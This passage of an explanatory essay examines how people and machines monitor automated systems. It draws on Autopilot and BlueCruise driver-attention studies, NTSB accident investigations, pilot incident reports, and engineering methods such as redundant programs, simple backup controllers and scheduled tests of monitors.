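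*Visual attention and steering wheel control*, another MIT study, tested with 16 Tesla owners whether this behaviour developed gradually as people tired of watching. It reports that immediately after switching Autopilot on, drivers looked down and at the centre of the dashboard more, and that the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32 percent. That is too soon for a vigilance decrement, so these drivers had evidently decided, perhaps without thinking about it, that they could safely look away.

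The drivers may sometimes have been right to watch less, since a rational monitor can often check a machine less when it rarely fails. But road hazards often leave only a second or two to respond. A two-second glance at the dashboard may be harmless on an empty motorway and disastrous behind a braking lorry, and an average over many glances does not distinguish between these cases.

Drivers' habits also change with experience. *Finding windows of opportunity* followed 14 people who were new to partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Over the month, they spent more time looking away from the road, although they learned to respond faster to the car's attention reminders.

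### The dispute over functional vigilance

Another MIT study of Autopilot was much more reassuring. Fridman and colleagues (2019), in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and found 8,729 "tricky situations" among them. Several people watched each one and discussed it until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time. In every case, they judged that the driver had.

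The researchers called this "functional vigilance", meaning that drivers could detect critical signals and judge when to let the car drive and when to take over. This is reasonable to measure, because a driver who looks away on an empty road but always looks back before a difficult junction may be safe. Casner and Schooler's pilots planned their attention in much the same way, with mixed success.

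Most of the situations involved this kind of planning. *MIT Study*, a summary by Rei on the technology site Slashdot, gives a slightly lower total of 8,682 situations and reports that drivers anticipated 90.6 percent of them and took over before a problem arose. In another 4.5 percent, drivers responded promptly to a problem that had already begun, and 4.9 percent fell under "other". Only about 390 cases therefore clearly tested whether drivers could react to trouble they had not foreseen.

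The choice of events is a bigger problem. Fridman and colleagues looked for tricky situations around disengagements, and most disengagements happen because an attentive driver decided to take over. Suppose drivers meet 1,000 hazards, take over in time in 900 cases and never notice the other 100, which pass harmlessly because the car handles them or another driver brakes. A study that starts from takeovers will include only the 900 and find a perfect record, although the drivers missed one hazard in ten. Investigators of crashes, such as those involving Ford's BlueCruise system, have the reverse problem, because they start from cases where something went wrong.

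The sample covered too few miles for the absence of crashes to mean much, although a crash caused by a missed hazard would have been hard to overlook. Rei reports 323,384 miles of driving, 34.8 percent of them (about 112,500) on Autopilot. American drivers average several hundred thousand miles between crashes that police record, so people could monitor Autopilot considerably worse than they drive and still cover 112,500 miles without such a crash.

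By those figures, drivers also met a tricky situation about every 13 miles on Autopilot, whereas the failures that worry safety researchers may be thousands of miles apart. Frequent problems remind drivers that the system is imperfect. Fridman and colleagues suggested that Autopilot's flaws might have helped keep drivers vigilant, as Edward Niedermeyer notes in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*. If so, drivers might be less vigilant with a more reliable system.

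Niedermeyer, who says an earlier quarrel with Fridman may affect his view, puts more weight on who took part. MIT recruited Tesla owners through flyers, social networks and online forums, where enthusiasts are likely to be overrepresented. Other participants borrowed MIT's cars after the researchers checked their driving records and gave them more thorough training than a typical buyer gets. Niedermeyer argues that fans of the company, some of them shareholders, would have driven carefully to make Autopilot look good.

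These are good reasons not to apply the result to all drivers, but they do not explain why it sounds so different from the glance study. Electrek reports that the 2021 glance study used data from the same MIT project, which Fridman had earlier led. Any effect of being filmed did not stop the project's participants from often looking away for more than two seconds. The difference more likely comes from what the researchers measured. Drivers can look at the road less and still take over in time in situations they anticipate. Neither study shows how they would respond to an unexpected hazard while looking away.

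### Recent road studies

Studies of drivers' own habits take years to conduct and publish, so the cars in them are often out of date. Researchers collected the data for the three-group Volvo trial between 2016 and 2019 but did not publish the journal article, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, until 2025.

In *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026) used four sets of naturalistic data, which included people with and without experience of Level 2 systems. Drivers did secondary tasks more often and spent a larger share of their time on phone tasks when the automation was on than when it was available but off. Several separate research groups have now found more distraction with automation, so a quirk of one car or one set of volunteers is unlikely to explain this. As in the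 Volvo trial, however, easier roads could account for some of the difference.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers in 99 car models, far more takeovers than earlier public datasets contained. They excluded those made only to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, and analysed the remaining 6,206. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the automation disengaged in 65.6 percent of cases. Much of the earlier research measured how fast people respond to an explicit request to take over, but Level 2 drivers often get no such request.

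Wang and Zhou measured danger by time to collision, the distance to the vehicle in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and gaining on it by 5 metres per second has a time to collision of four seconds. In 2,031 takeovers, the gap was still closing when the automation disengaged. In 78.5 percent of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, time to collision reached its minimum an average of about 1.2 seconds after the handover.

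The finding shows that danger can keep growing after a driver takes over, so a study that counts the driver as safe at the moment of disengagement may miss the most dangerous second. It does not prove that the drivers reacted late. Wang and Zhou selected cases in which the gap was still closing, so the danger would usually keep growing until the brakes took effect, even with an alert driver.

Wang and Zhou also found some evidence that drivers were monitoring the car. They fitted a model to how people braked after taking over, then used it to estimate how a human would have driven just before. Takeovers were more likely when the automation let the car approach the one ahead faster, relative to the remaining distance, than the model predicted. Drivers apparently noticed that the car was not braking as they would have, and took over.

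Unlike Fridman and colleagues, they compared takeovers with similar approaches in which the automation stayed on. But they did not check whether a driver should have intervened in those approaches, so the comparison cannot identify hazards that drivers missed. The published clips show the road but not the driver's face, so we cannot tell which drivers were watching the road. The drivers may also not be typical, because the recordings came from openpilot, driver-assistance software that enthusiasts add to their own cars, although the car's factory-installed system was driving in about two thirds of the clips.

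To estimate how often drivers miss hazards, analysts would have to identify the hazards from the road video without knowing what the driver did, and then check the driver's gaze and response. Even a very large study of this kind would contain few serious failures. Researchers can stage a failure on a test track, where the car is real and they control the hazard, but Wang and Zhou describe such studies as small and scripted. Researchers can also surprise each driver only once, because a driver who has met one staged hazard will probably watch for the next, as Manzey's students did after the diagnostic aid had misled them.

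## What accident investigations show

Researchers can't stage a failure that kills someone, so evidence about the worst failures comes from accidents. Investigators can often reconstruct an accident second by second, including what each machine did and where the operator was looking. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated several accidents in which a person was supervising an automated system. In these accidents, a machine monitor that might have caught the failure was missing, switched off or ineffective.

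### The Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston, steered by an autopilot that took its position from a GPS receiver. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the GPS antenna came loose within about an hour. The receiver chirped briefly and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The estimates did not account for drift from wind and current. Small letters on the display showed the change, but nobody acted on them. The autopilot followed the estimates for about a day and a half, until the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt.

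The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took it from the receiver that had lost its signal. The bridge also had Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system that would have shown the error, but the officers treated it as a backup for GPS. On the last evening, the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar roughly where he expected the one marking the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. The buoy he saw marked a wreck. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. Lookouts later reported lights and then blue and white water ahead, but the second officer did not change course.

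The autopilot compared the GPS position with its own dead reckoning and would have raised an alarm if the two had diverged. Once the cable came loose, both calculations used the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed. This was a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both a system and its monitor. The depth sounder also had an alarm, but someone had left it set to a depth of zero.

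The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, along with poor training, procedures and bridge design. Models of how often a monitor should look would not have helped these officers, because such models apply only when looking can reveal the failure. Plotting the GPS position every ten minutes would only have repeated the same error.

### The test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car, driving itself, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her and each time discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would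 cross the car's path.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software identified an imminent collision. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, which gave the operator time to act. After that second, it would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, and in Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic emergency braking, but this was off whenever Uber's software was driving. When Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with that braking on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 runs and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

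A camera inside the car showed that the operator spent about a third of the trip looking down, towards a phone that was streaming a television show. Her last look down lasted for about five of the six seconds before impact. She turned the wheel just before the car hit Herzberg and braked just after.

Uber had made the operator the last safeguard while removing checks on her. Its test cars carried two operators until autumn 2017, when the company cut this to one. A second operator might not have prevented the crash, because two people monitoring the same system can rely too much on each other. Managers could also have reviewed video of operators after their trips but rarely did. That is harder to excuse, because an operator who spends a third of a trip looking at a phone would have been easy to spot. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak oversight and risk assessment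 as contributing factors.

### The BlueCruise crashes

Ford's partial driving automation, BlueCruise, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways as long as they watch the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) describes two night-time crashes involving 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es. On 24 February 2024, one hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, and killed its driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another hit a Hyundai whose driver had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota to help. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota both died. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away in either crash.

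Each Ford had a driver monitoring system that used a camera on the steering column to estimate where the driver was looking. It counted drivers as watching the road only when they looked at the windscreen. If the driver looked elsewhere for five continuous seconds, the car displayed a warning, with a chime unless the driver was looking at the instrument panel. Drivers who ignored this got more urgent warnings, and eventually the car braked.

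However, looking at the road for just 0.2 seconds reset the timer. A driver could look down for 4.8 seconds, look up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without a warning. At 75 mph, the car would travel about 160 metres each time the driver looked down.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and speed limit | 75 mph in a 70 mph zone | 72 mph in a 45 mph zone |
| Warnings to look at the road | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
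| Driver's gaze in the last 5 seconds | 4 seconds on the central screen, 1 second on the road | Towards the windscreen throughout |
| Monitor's classification in the last 5 seconds | Attentive, with medium to high confidence | Attentive, with high confidence |
| Time for which the stopped car could be in view | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds, or less if traffic blocked the view |
| Alcohol | Police found no signs that the Ford driver was drunk | Ford driver at roughly twice the legal standard |

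The San Antonio driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. When the second warning came, the Honda was about 270 metres ahead on a straight, lit road. A car at that speed needs roughly 150 metres to stop, so a driver who then kept looking at the road would have had time to stop. But in the last five seconds the San Antonio driver looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and each glance reset the timer.

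People often miss unexpected things in such short glances. The NTSB cites an experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) in which people watched very brief clips of road scenes. When only 1 percent of the clips contained a hazard, people missed 57 percent of the hazards, even though these were obvious.

Euro NCAP, a European car safety programme, sets a stricter standard for its top ratings. It requires a warning after the driver looks away for three seconds, and another when shorter glances away add up to ten seconds within half a minute. Only a two-second look at the road resets that count. Under these rules, the driver would have received his last warning for a long glance at least two seconds earlier, and his final glances at the road would not have reset the count. He might still have hit the Honda, because he had looked back at the screen within seconds of a warning.

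In the Philadelphia crash, the monitor failed differently. A still image from two seconds before impact shows the driver holding a dark object, apparently a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators later had a man in a similar car look at a phone held in the same place, the monitor classified him as looking through the windscreen. Its camera could estimate the direction of his gaze but could not detect that a phone was in the way.

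This test proves that the driver could have used her phone without getting a warning, but not that she did. Phone records show no call or text message at the time of the crash, and investigators could not examine the phone itself for other activity.

### Alcohol, speed and braking

Alcohol could explain the Philadelphia driver's failure to react even if she was looking at the road. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, above Pennsylvania's 0.08 standard for presuming impairment, and a blood test also found cannabis. Ford had not designed the monitor to detect impairment. The car's separate drowsiness warning relies on how the driver steers, so it works only in manual driving.

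Speed also reduced the time to react. At 71 mph, the stopped Hyundai could have been in view for about five seconds, compared with nearly eight at the work zone's 45 mph limit. Another car swerved around it shortly before the crash and may have hidden it for part of that time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time to react, but it did not establish whether a sober, attentive driver at 72 mph could have avoided the crash.

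Both cars were going faster than 65 mph. Above that speed, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for vehicles that its sensors have never registered as moving, because Ford wanted to prevent sudden braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but did not mention the 65 mph limit.

Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars but never activated. The Philadelphia car's sensors registered the Hyundai as a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with too little confidence to trigger the brakes. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to react to a stationary car at night and at high speed. The drivers were therefore the only real protection against a stopped car, and each car's monitor classified its driver as attentive.

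### The recommendations and Ford's response

The NTSB can recommend changes but not order them. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, to require driver monitors that add up short glances, distinguish the road from a phone held in front of it, and time their warnings to minimize how long drivers look away from the road. It also wants partial automation systems to record what they were doing before a crash and automatically notify the manufacturer.

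The NTSB asked Ford to improve its monitors in the same way, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and restrict speeding. Ford's speed-limiting cruise control is optional and lets drivers choose a speed up to 20 mph above the limit. Even with it on, the Philadelphia car could have entered the work zone at 65 mph.

Ford spokesperson Amy Mast said in a statement carried by ArcaMax that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol was "a key factor in these incidents". Ford promised to take the recommendations seriously.

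The statement does not answer the NTSB's main criticism, which is that the monitor worked as designed and the design was inadequate. The module that should have saved the San Antonio car's automation data apparently did fail, because it saved nothing about the crash. Alcohol played a different part in each crash. In San Antonio the drunk driver was in the stopped Honda, which may explain why the Honda was there but not why the Ford hit it. Shepardson of Reuters reports that Ford described the driver of the Ford as impaired in only one of the crashes, and that NHTSA has three investigations of BlueCruise pending. Levin reports in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that Ford has since announced a second generation of the system, which can handle motorway interchanges but which the driver must still supervise.

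### Judging from the outcome

Investigators can prove from a single crash that a monitor has a gap, and they can confirm it by testing an identical car. They can't tell from the crash how often the monitor fails this way, because nobody investigates the trips on which the driver looked up in time.

Finding a distracted driver in a crashed car is also weak evidence that distraction caused the crash, unless investigators know how often drivers are normally distracted. In one group in the Volvo trial, drivers were distracted for about a third of the time they used automation. If BlueCruise drivers behaved like them and distraction made no difference to safety, both drivers would be distracted in about one in nine random pairs of crashes. The evidence that distraction caused the San Antonio crash is stronger because the driver's glances explain in detail how he missed the Honda.

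*Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* (Dnistran) reports that Ford's customers reached 1 billion hands-free miles in autumn 2026. About 12 people die per billion miles driven on American roads. By the end of 2025, Ford had reported three fatal crashes involving its partial automation. These figures don't show that BlueCruise is safer than manual driving, because motorways are much safer than other roads and cars with BlueCruise are fairly new.

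The count of crashes is probably incomplete too. Ford learned about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an internet forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla filed about 85 percent of the reports that NHTSA requires on crashes involving partial automation. The NTSB thinks other companies miss many crashes because their cars do not report them automatically.

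Comparing whole fleets avoids some of these problems because it includes cars that never crashed. The NTSB cites a 2024 IIHS study that found no lower crash rates among Nissans and BMWs with partial automation than among similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features. If supervised automation greatly reduced crashes, such a study should have found some sign of it. But the study grouped cars by whether they had the feature, regardless of whether drivers were using it, so it provides little evidence about the risk while the automation is on.

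Investigators also know the outcome, which can make a hazard seem more obvious than it was. The NTSB said the San Antonio driver had "adequate opportunity" to respond, and a woman driving manually ahead of him did avoid the Honda. But she missed it only narrowly, and the NTSB acknowledges that it is hard to tell at night whether a car ahead is stationary. In Philadelphia, the driver who swerved around the stopped cars lost control and hit the barriers. People could avoid these hazards, but not easily.

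### Complacency as a folk model

In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that "complacency" is a folk model, an everyday idea that sounds like a scientific explanation but only replaces one label with another. For example, an investigator says that the crew missed a failure because they were complacent, then cites the missed failure as evidence of complacency. No evidence could disprove such a claim. Dekker and Hollnagel also objected that people apply these labels to situations they were never meant for, and wanted researchers to describe what operators actually do.

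The NTSB's reasoning is sometimes circular in this way. In several earlier crashes involving partial automation, drivers did not respond to an obvious hazard, and the NTSB inferred from this that they had disengaged. In Philadelphia, it again used the driver's lack of response as part of its evidence for disengagement. It then attributed the disengagement partly to complacency, although drunkenness would explain the same facts.

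In *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied that researchers can measure such concepts through behaviour, bodily responses and ratings, separately from whether the person succeeds at the task. The concepts also lead to predictions that experiments could disprove. For example, if competing tasks cause complacency, people with no other task should catch more of an automated monitor's misses, and in the 1993 experiment they did.

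This reply defends the experiments well, but it covers accident reports only when investigators have measured the operator's behaviour independently of the outcome. The Tempe video meets that standard because it shows the operator looking down throughout the trip, not just before the crash. The San Antonio gaze data partly meet it. The driver looked away twice within about half a minute, for at least five seconds each time. At 75 mph that is too long by almost any measure, and few people would risk it while steering by hand. But the gaze data don't show what the driver believed about the car. The reply also focuses on trust, but in the life-support experiments the students' trust ratings recovered while their checking hardly changed.

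"Overreliance" describes different failures in these two accidents. The Royal Majesty's officers checked their position every hour but relied on one source, while the Tempe operator was hardly watching. An instruction to pay more attention might have helped the Tempe operator, but the ship's officers needed to compare GPS with Loran-C. A report that gives only the label omits the information needed to prevent the next accident.

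In her *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that decades of research had found people "poorly suited for automation monitoring tasks". The NTSB's report cites the 1993 experiment in support. Investigators are therefore using laboratory findings to interpret crashes, so their verdicts of complacency should not count as independent confirmation of those findings.

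### Pilots' incident reports

Pilots' incident reports are a partial check, because they include mistakes that someone caught before they caused harm. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential, voluntary reports from pilots and others. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and Kurt Korte examined these reports in 1994 and found a probable failure of monitoring in 77 percent of the incidents where overreliance on automation was suspected. The figure is high partly because analysts would rarely have suspected overreliance in crews who were monitoring well.

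Key Dismukes, Grant Young and Robert Sumwalt (1998) studied 107 reports in which crews became absorbed in one task and neglected another. In 69 percent of cases, the crews failed to monitor the aircraft or the other pilot. This fits the experiments in which other work drew people's attention away from automated gauges, and suggests that hindsight after disasters does not fully explain the pattern. But the researchers had chosen reports about neglected tasks, and pilots cannot report a lapse they never noticed. Pilots who report an unintentional violation can also gain some protection from penalties, so incidents that broke a rule are probably overrepresented.

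Observers on ordinary flights can count lapses regardless of the outcome. In 2010, Dismukes and Ben Berman used cockpit observers on 60 airline flights, with the pilots' knowledge. The observers recorded 899 departures from procedure. Of these, 391 were monitoring failures, an average of more than six per flight, though many were minor, such as a missed callout. If normal flights contain this many lapses, investigators will find one before almost any accident, whether or not it was the cause.

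## Machines that check the automation

Unlike the pilots whom Dismukes and Berman observed, a machine monitor does not get bored or interrupted. But it can detect only the failures its designers equipped it to detect, and it can break down.

### Timers, comparisons and limits

The simplest monitor is a watchdog timer, which restarts a computer or shuts down the equipment when its countdown reaches zero. A working computer resets the timer regularly, so the countdown finishes only if the computer crashes or gets stuck. The timer can't detect a wrong answer that arrives on time. It also misses a partial breakdown if the part of the program that resets it keeps running. Ford's attention timer had a similar weakness, because a quick glance reset it even if the driver had taken nothing in.

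Engineers can catch some wrong answers by giving two separate channels the same job and comparing their results. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two early examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed.

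A disagreement between two channels doesn't show which one is wrong, so this method suits systems that can stop safely. With three channels, two can outvote a faulty third and the system can keep running. Neither arrangement catches an error that the channels share, as when the Royal Majesty's autopilot compared two positions that both ignored the current.

Engineers can also limit what a system may do. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* describes a pump that delivers morphine when a hospital patient presses a button. Nobody can verify that the patient will press it safely, but engineers can stop the pump from exceeding a set dose. This limit blocks any larger dose, whatever the cause, though a dose within the limit can still be too strong for a frail patient.

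Limits can also be wrong. In May 1997 the Airbus A300 flying as American Airlines Flight 903 went into a series of stalls. Its monitoring equipment treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as a sign of a faulty data connection. The aircraft did roll faster than that, so the equipment reset the connection, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) point out in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that the monitor had worked as specified.

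### A simple controller in reserve

In the Simplex architecture, a simple controller that engineers have verified takes over when a complex one starts to go wrong. Sha explains the idea with two programs for sorting a list, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that they haven't. The fast program may rearrange the items but not change them. When it finishes, a checker goes through the list once to see whether the items are in order, which is much easier than sorting them. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct.

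It is harder to check a vehicle's controller, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is the right one. The monitor instead checks whether the backup controller could still keep the vehicle safe afterwards. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the example of a car heading for a wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer save it. The monitor has to act while the car can still stop. At speed v and braking rate a, the car needs:

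stopping distance = v²/(2a)

A car travelling towards a wall at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour) needs 75 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 6 metres per second every second. If the monitor and brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels another 15 metres, so the monitor must intervene at least 90 metres from the wall.

According to Sha, the Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controller is complex, while its secondary controller is based on one that had flown the 747 for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the secondary one can handle.

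This approach, also called run-time assurance, can catch any failure of the complex controller that would take the vehicle outside the safe region. Engineers don't need to understand that controller, and according to Hobbs and colleagues, they can change it without repeating the safety verification. But the guarantee depends on an accurate model of the vehicle. If ice reduces the braking rate to 2 metres per second every second, the same car needs 225 metres to stop, and a monitor that assumes a dry road will act far too late. The monitor will also fail if its sensors misjudge the distance, or if the danger is something other than the wall.

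### Shared causes of failure

Suppose a system and its monitor each fail once in every 1,000 times they have to work. If they fail independently, both fail together once in a million times.

If 5 percent of failures have a common cause that disables both devices, such as a power cut or a mistake in the specification, both fail in about 0.05 × 1/1,000 of demands, or 5 in 100,000. That is about fifty times as often as if their failures were independent. Making each device ten times more reliable would make independent double failures a hundred times rarer, but would reduce the total only about tenfold if the common share stayed at 5 percent. A third device vulnerable to the same causes would hardly help. At the original failure rate, engineers would have to reduce the common share to 0.1 percent to get common-cause failures down to one in a million demands.

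Spare hardware protects well against wear because two parts rarely wear out at the same moment. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that redundancy does not automatically protect against design faults in software. Two copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so in N-version programming several people or teams write separate programs from one specification, and the system takes a majority vote.

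Programs can fail on the same demands even if their authors never communicate, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose that 1 percent of demands are hard, and that two programs each fail on a random tenth of the hard demands and on none of the rest. Each program then fails on one demand in 1,000. Both fail on one hard demand in 100, or one demand in 10,000 overall, which is a hundred times the rate found by multiplying their individual failure rates.

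### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without consulting each other. The programs used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of another, extensively tested program.

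The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. These common faults involved programs from both universities, so similar teaching at one of them doesn't explain the shared mistakes.

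The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it. The original paper had said that the result might not extend to other programs and did not mean that the method never works.

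The published counts show a large benefit from a second program. On average, a single program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while a pair failed together on about 13. The second program therefore made failure about 50 times less likely. A designer who assumed the programs failed independently would have expected it to be nearly 2,000 times less likely. Comparing the two outputs would also catch some of those 13 failures, because two programs can give different wrong answers to the same input.

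Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that designers can't use tests to establish independence when they need extreme reliability. The usual target for the most critical aircraft functions is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours (about 114,000 years).

AI has made it easy to write many versions of a program, which has revived interest in the method, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But AI systems also make the same mistakes as each other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five AI coding agents using 23 models, and found substantial shared failure, although diversity helped. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*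 (2026) found that models that produce outputs in similar ways tend to make the same errors, which is a problem for anyone using one AI model to check another.

### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which engineers can multiply two probabilities without assuming that two programs fail independently. The case requires what they call a "possibly perfect" monitor, one so simple that it may have no design fault that could cause a critical failure.

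Let P<sub>A</sub> be the probability that the complex system fails on a random demand. Let P<sub>B</sub> be the probability that the monitor is imperfect, which means that it would fail on at least one possible demand. A perfect monitor catches every failure of the system. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that an imperfect monitor fails whenever the system does. Both can then fail only if the system fails and the monitor is imperfect:

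P(both fail) ≤ P<sub>A</sub> × P<sub>B</sub>

The probability that the system fails on a demand can be multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect, because whether the monitor is imperfect doesn't change from one demand to the next. A hard demand can make two faulty programs fail together, but it can't introduce a fault into a monitor that has none. So if both probabilities are known, a system failure on one demand gives no evidence about whether the monitor is perfect.

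In practice, assessors have to estimate both probabilities, and the same evidence may affect both estimates. If the system fails in testing because its designers misunderstood the requirements, the monitor's designers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for common causes, which makes the bound approximately C + P<sub>A</sub> × P<sub>B</sub>. Their example uses 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for P<sub>A</sub> and 1 in 100 for P<sub>B</sub>, which gives about 2 failures in 100,000 demands. Reducing P<sub>A</sub> and P<sub>B</sub> to 1 in 10,000 each would only halve the bound, because C would remain. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) later returned to the problem of dependence between an assessor's beliefs about the system and the monitor.

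Simplicity helps because it makes a low P<sub>B</sub> believable. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one contains about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it tests its own hardware, and nobody thought it plausible that so much software was free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so a claim that its design has no faults is easier to defend. Engineers can also prove that a small program meets its specification for every input, whereas tests cover only some inputs.

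The weak point in Littlewood and Rushby's result is P<sub>B</sub>, the probability that the monitor has a fault. A particular monitor either has a fault or doesn't, and tests can reveal a fault but can't measure the probability that one exists. Littlewood and Rushby suggest considering all the programs that similar developers might have written for the same job and estimating what share would be imperfect. They acknowledge that nobody has experience of making such estimates. Their result is still a good reason to keep monitors simple, but engineers should be cautious about any precise failure rate they calculate from it.

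### Monitors that fail silently

A perfectly designed monitor can still break down physically. If it only acts when something goes wrong, a broken monitor looks the same as a working one during normal operation. Engineers call this hidden fault a latent failure and look for it with scheduled tests.

Suppose that a monitor breaks down once in 10,000 hours on average, and that engineers test it at intervals of T hours and repair it at once. A breakdown then lasts about T/2 hours on average, for the same reason as in the earlier illustration of a person checking a machine. The monitor is out of action for about this share of the time:

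T/(2 × 10,000)

The monitor is out of action about 3.7 percent of the time with monthly tests and 0.12 percent with daily tests. If the system it monitors fails once a year, a failure will happen while the monitor is out of action about every 27 years with monthly tests and about every 830 years with daily tests. If nobody ever tests the monitor, it has about a 99 percent chance of breaking down within five years.

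Engineers can also test too often. If each test takes the monitor out of action for an hour, daily tests alone disable it 4.2 percent of the time. The square-root formula for a person's checks also applies here, and it gives a best interval of about six days. At that interval, the monitor is out of action 1.4 percent of the time.

Scheduled tests largely solve Bainbridge's problem of needing alarms on alarms. The tester knows what the monitor should do, so a missing alarm reveals the fault, just as fake weapons reveal a screener's misses. The tester doesn't have to watch constantly, and a skipped test leaves a gap in the records that a manager can notice. Designers can also make some faults detectable between tests. Hobbs and colleagues describe "heartbeat" signals that components send regularly, so a missing signal indicates a breakdown. They also describe checks that stop a ground-collision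 system from acting on faulty navigation data.

But tests miss some kinds of fault. If one breakdown in ten is of a kind they miss, the monitor has about a 35 percent chance of having such a fault after five years, however often engineers test it. Tests also can't reveal a wrong specification if the tester uses it to decide what the monitor should do. And if the tester feeds in artificial readings, the monitor can pass even though it shares a faulty sensor with the system.

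Monitors can also shut a system down when nothing is wrong. A monitor that checks a reactor ten times a second makes about 315 million checks a year. Even if only one check in a million gives a false alarm, the monitor will shut down the reactor almost every day. Engineers can require two of three monitors to agree before a shutdown, but then two broken monitors can prevent a necessary one. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the system. As Hobbs and colleagues note, people can usually take the stairs if a lift stops unnecessarily, but the pilots of Flight 903 needed their displays immediately.

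### Fuel in the wrong tanks

On 8 February 2005 an Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London when two of its four engines lost power over Europe. The tanks that fed them were empty and the tanks for the other two engines were very low, although other tanks in the aircraft held plenty of fuel. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam.

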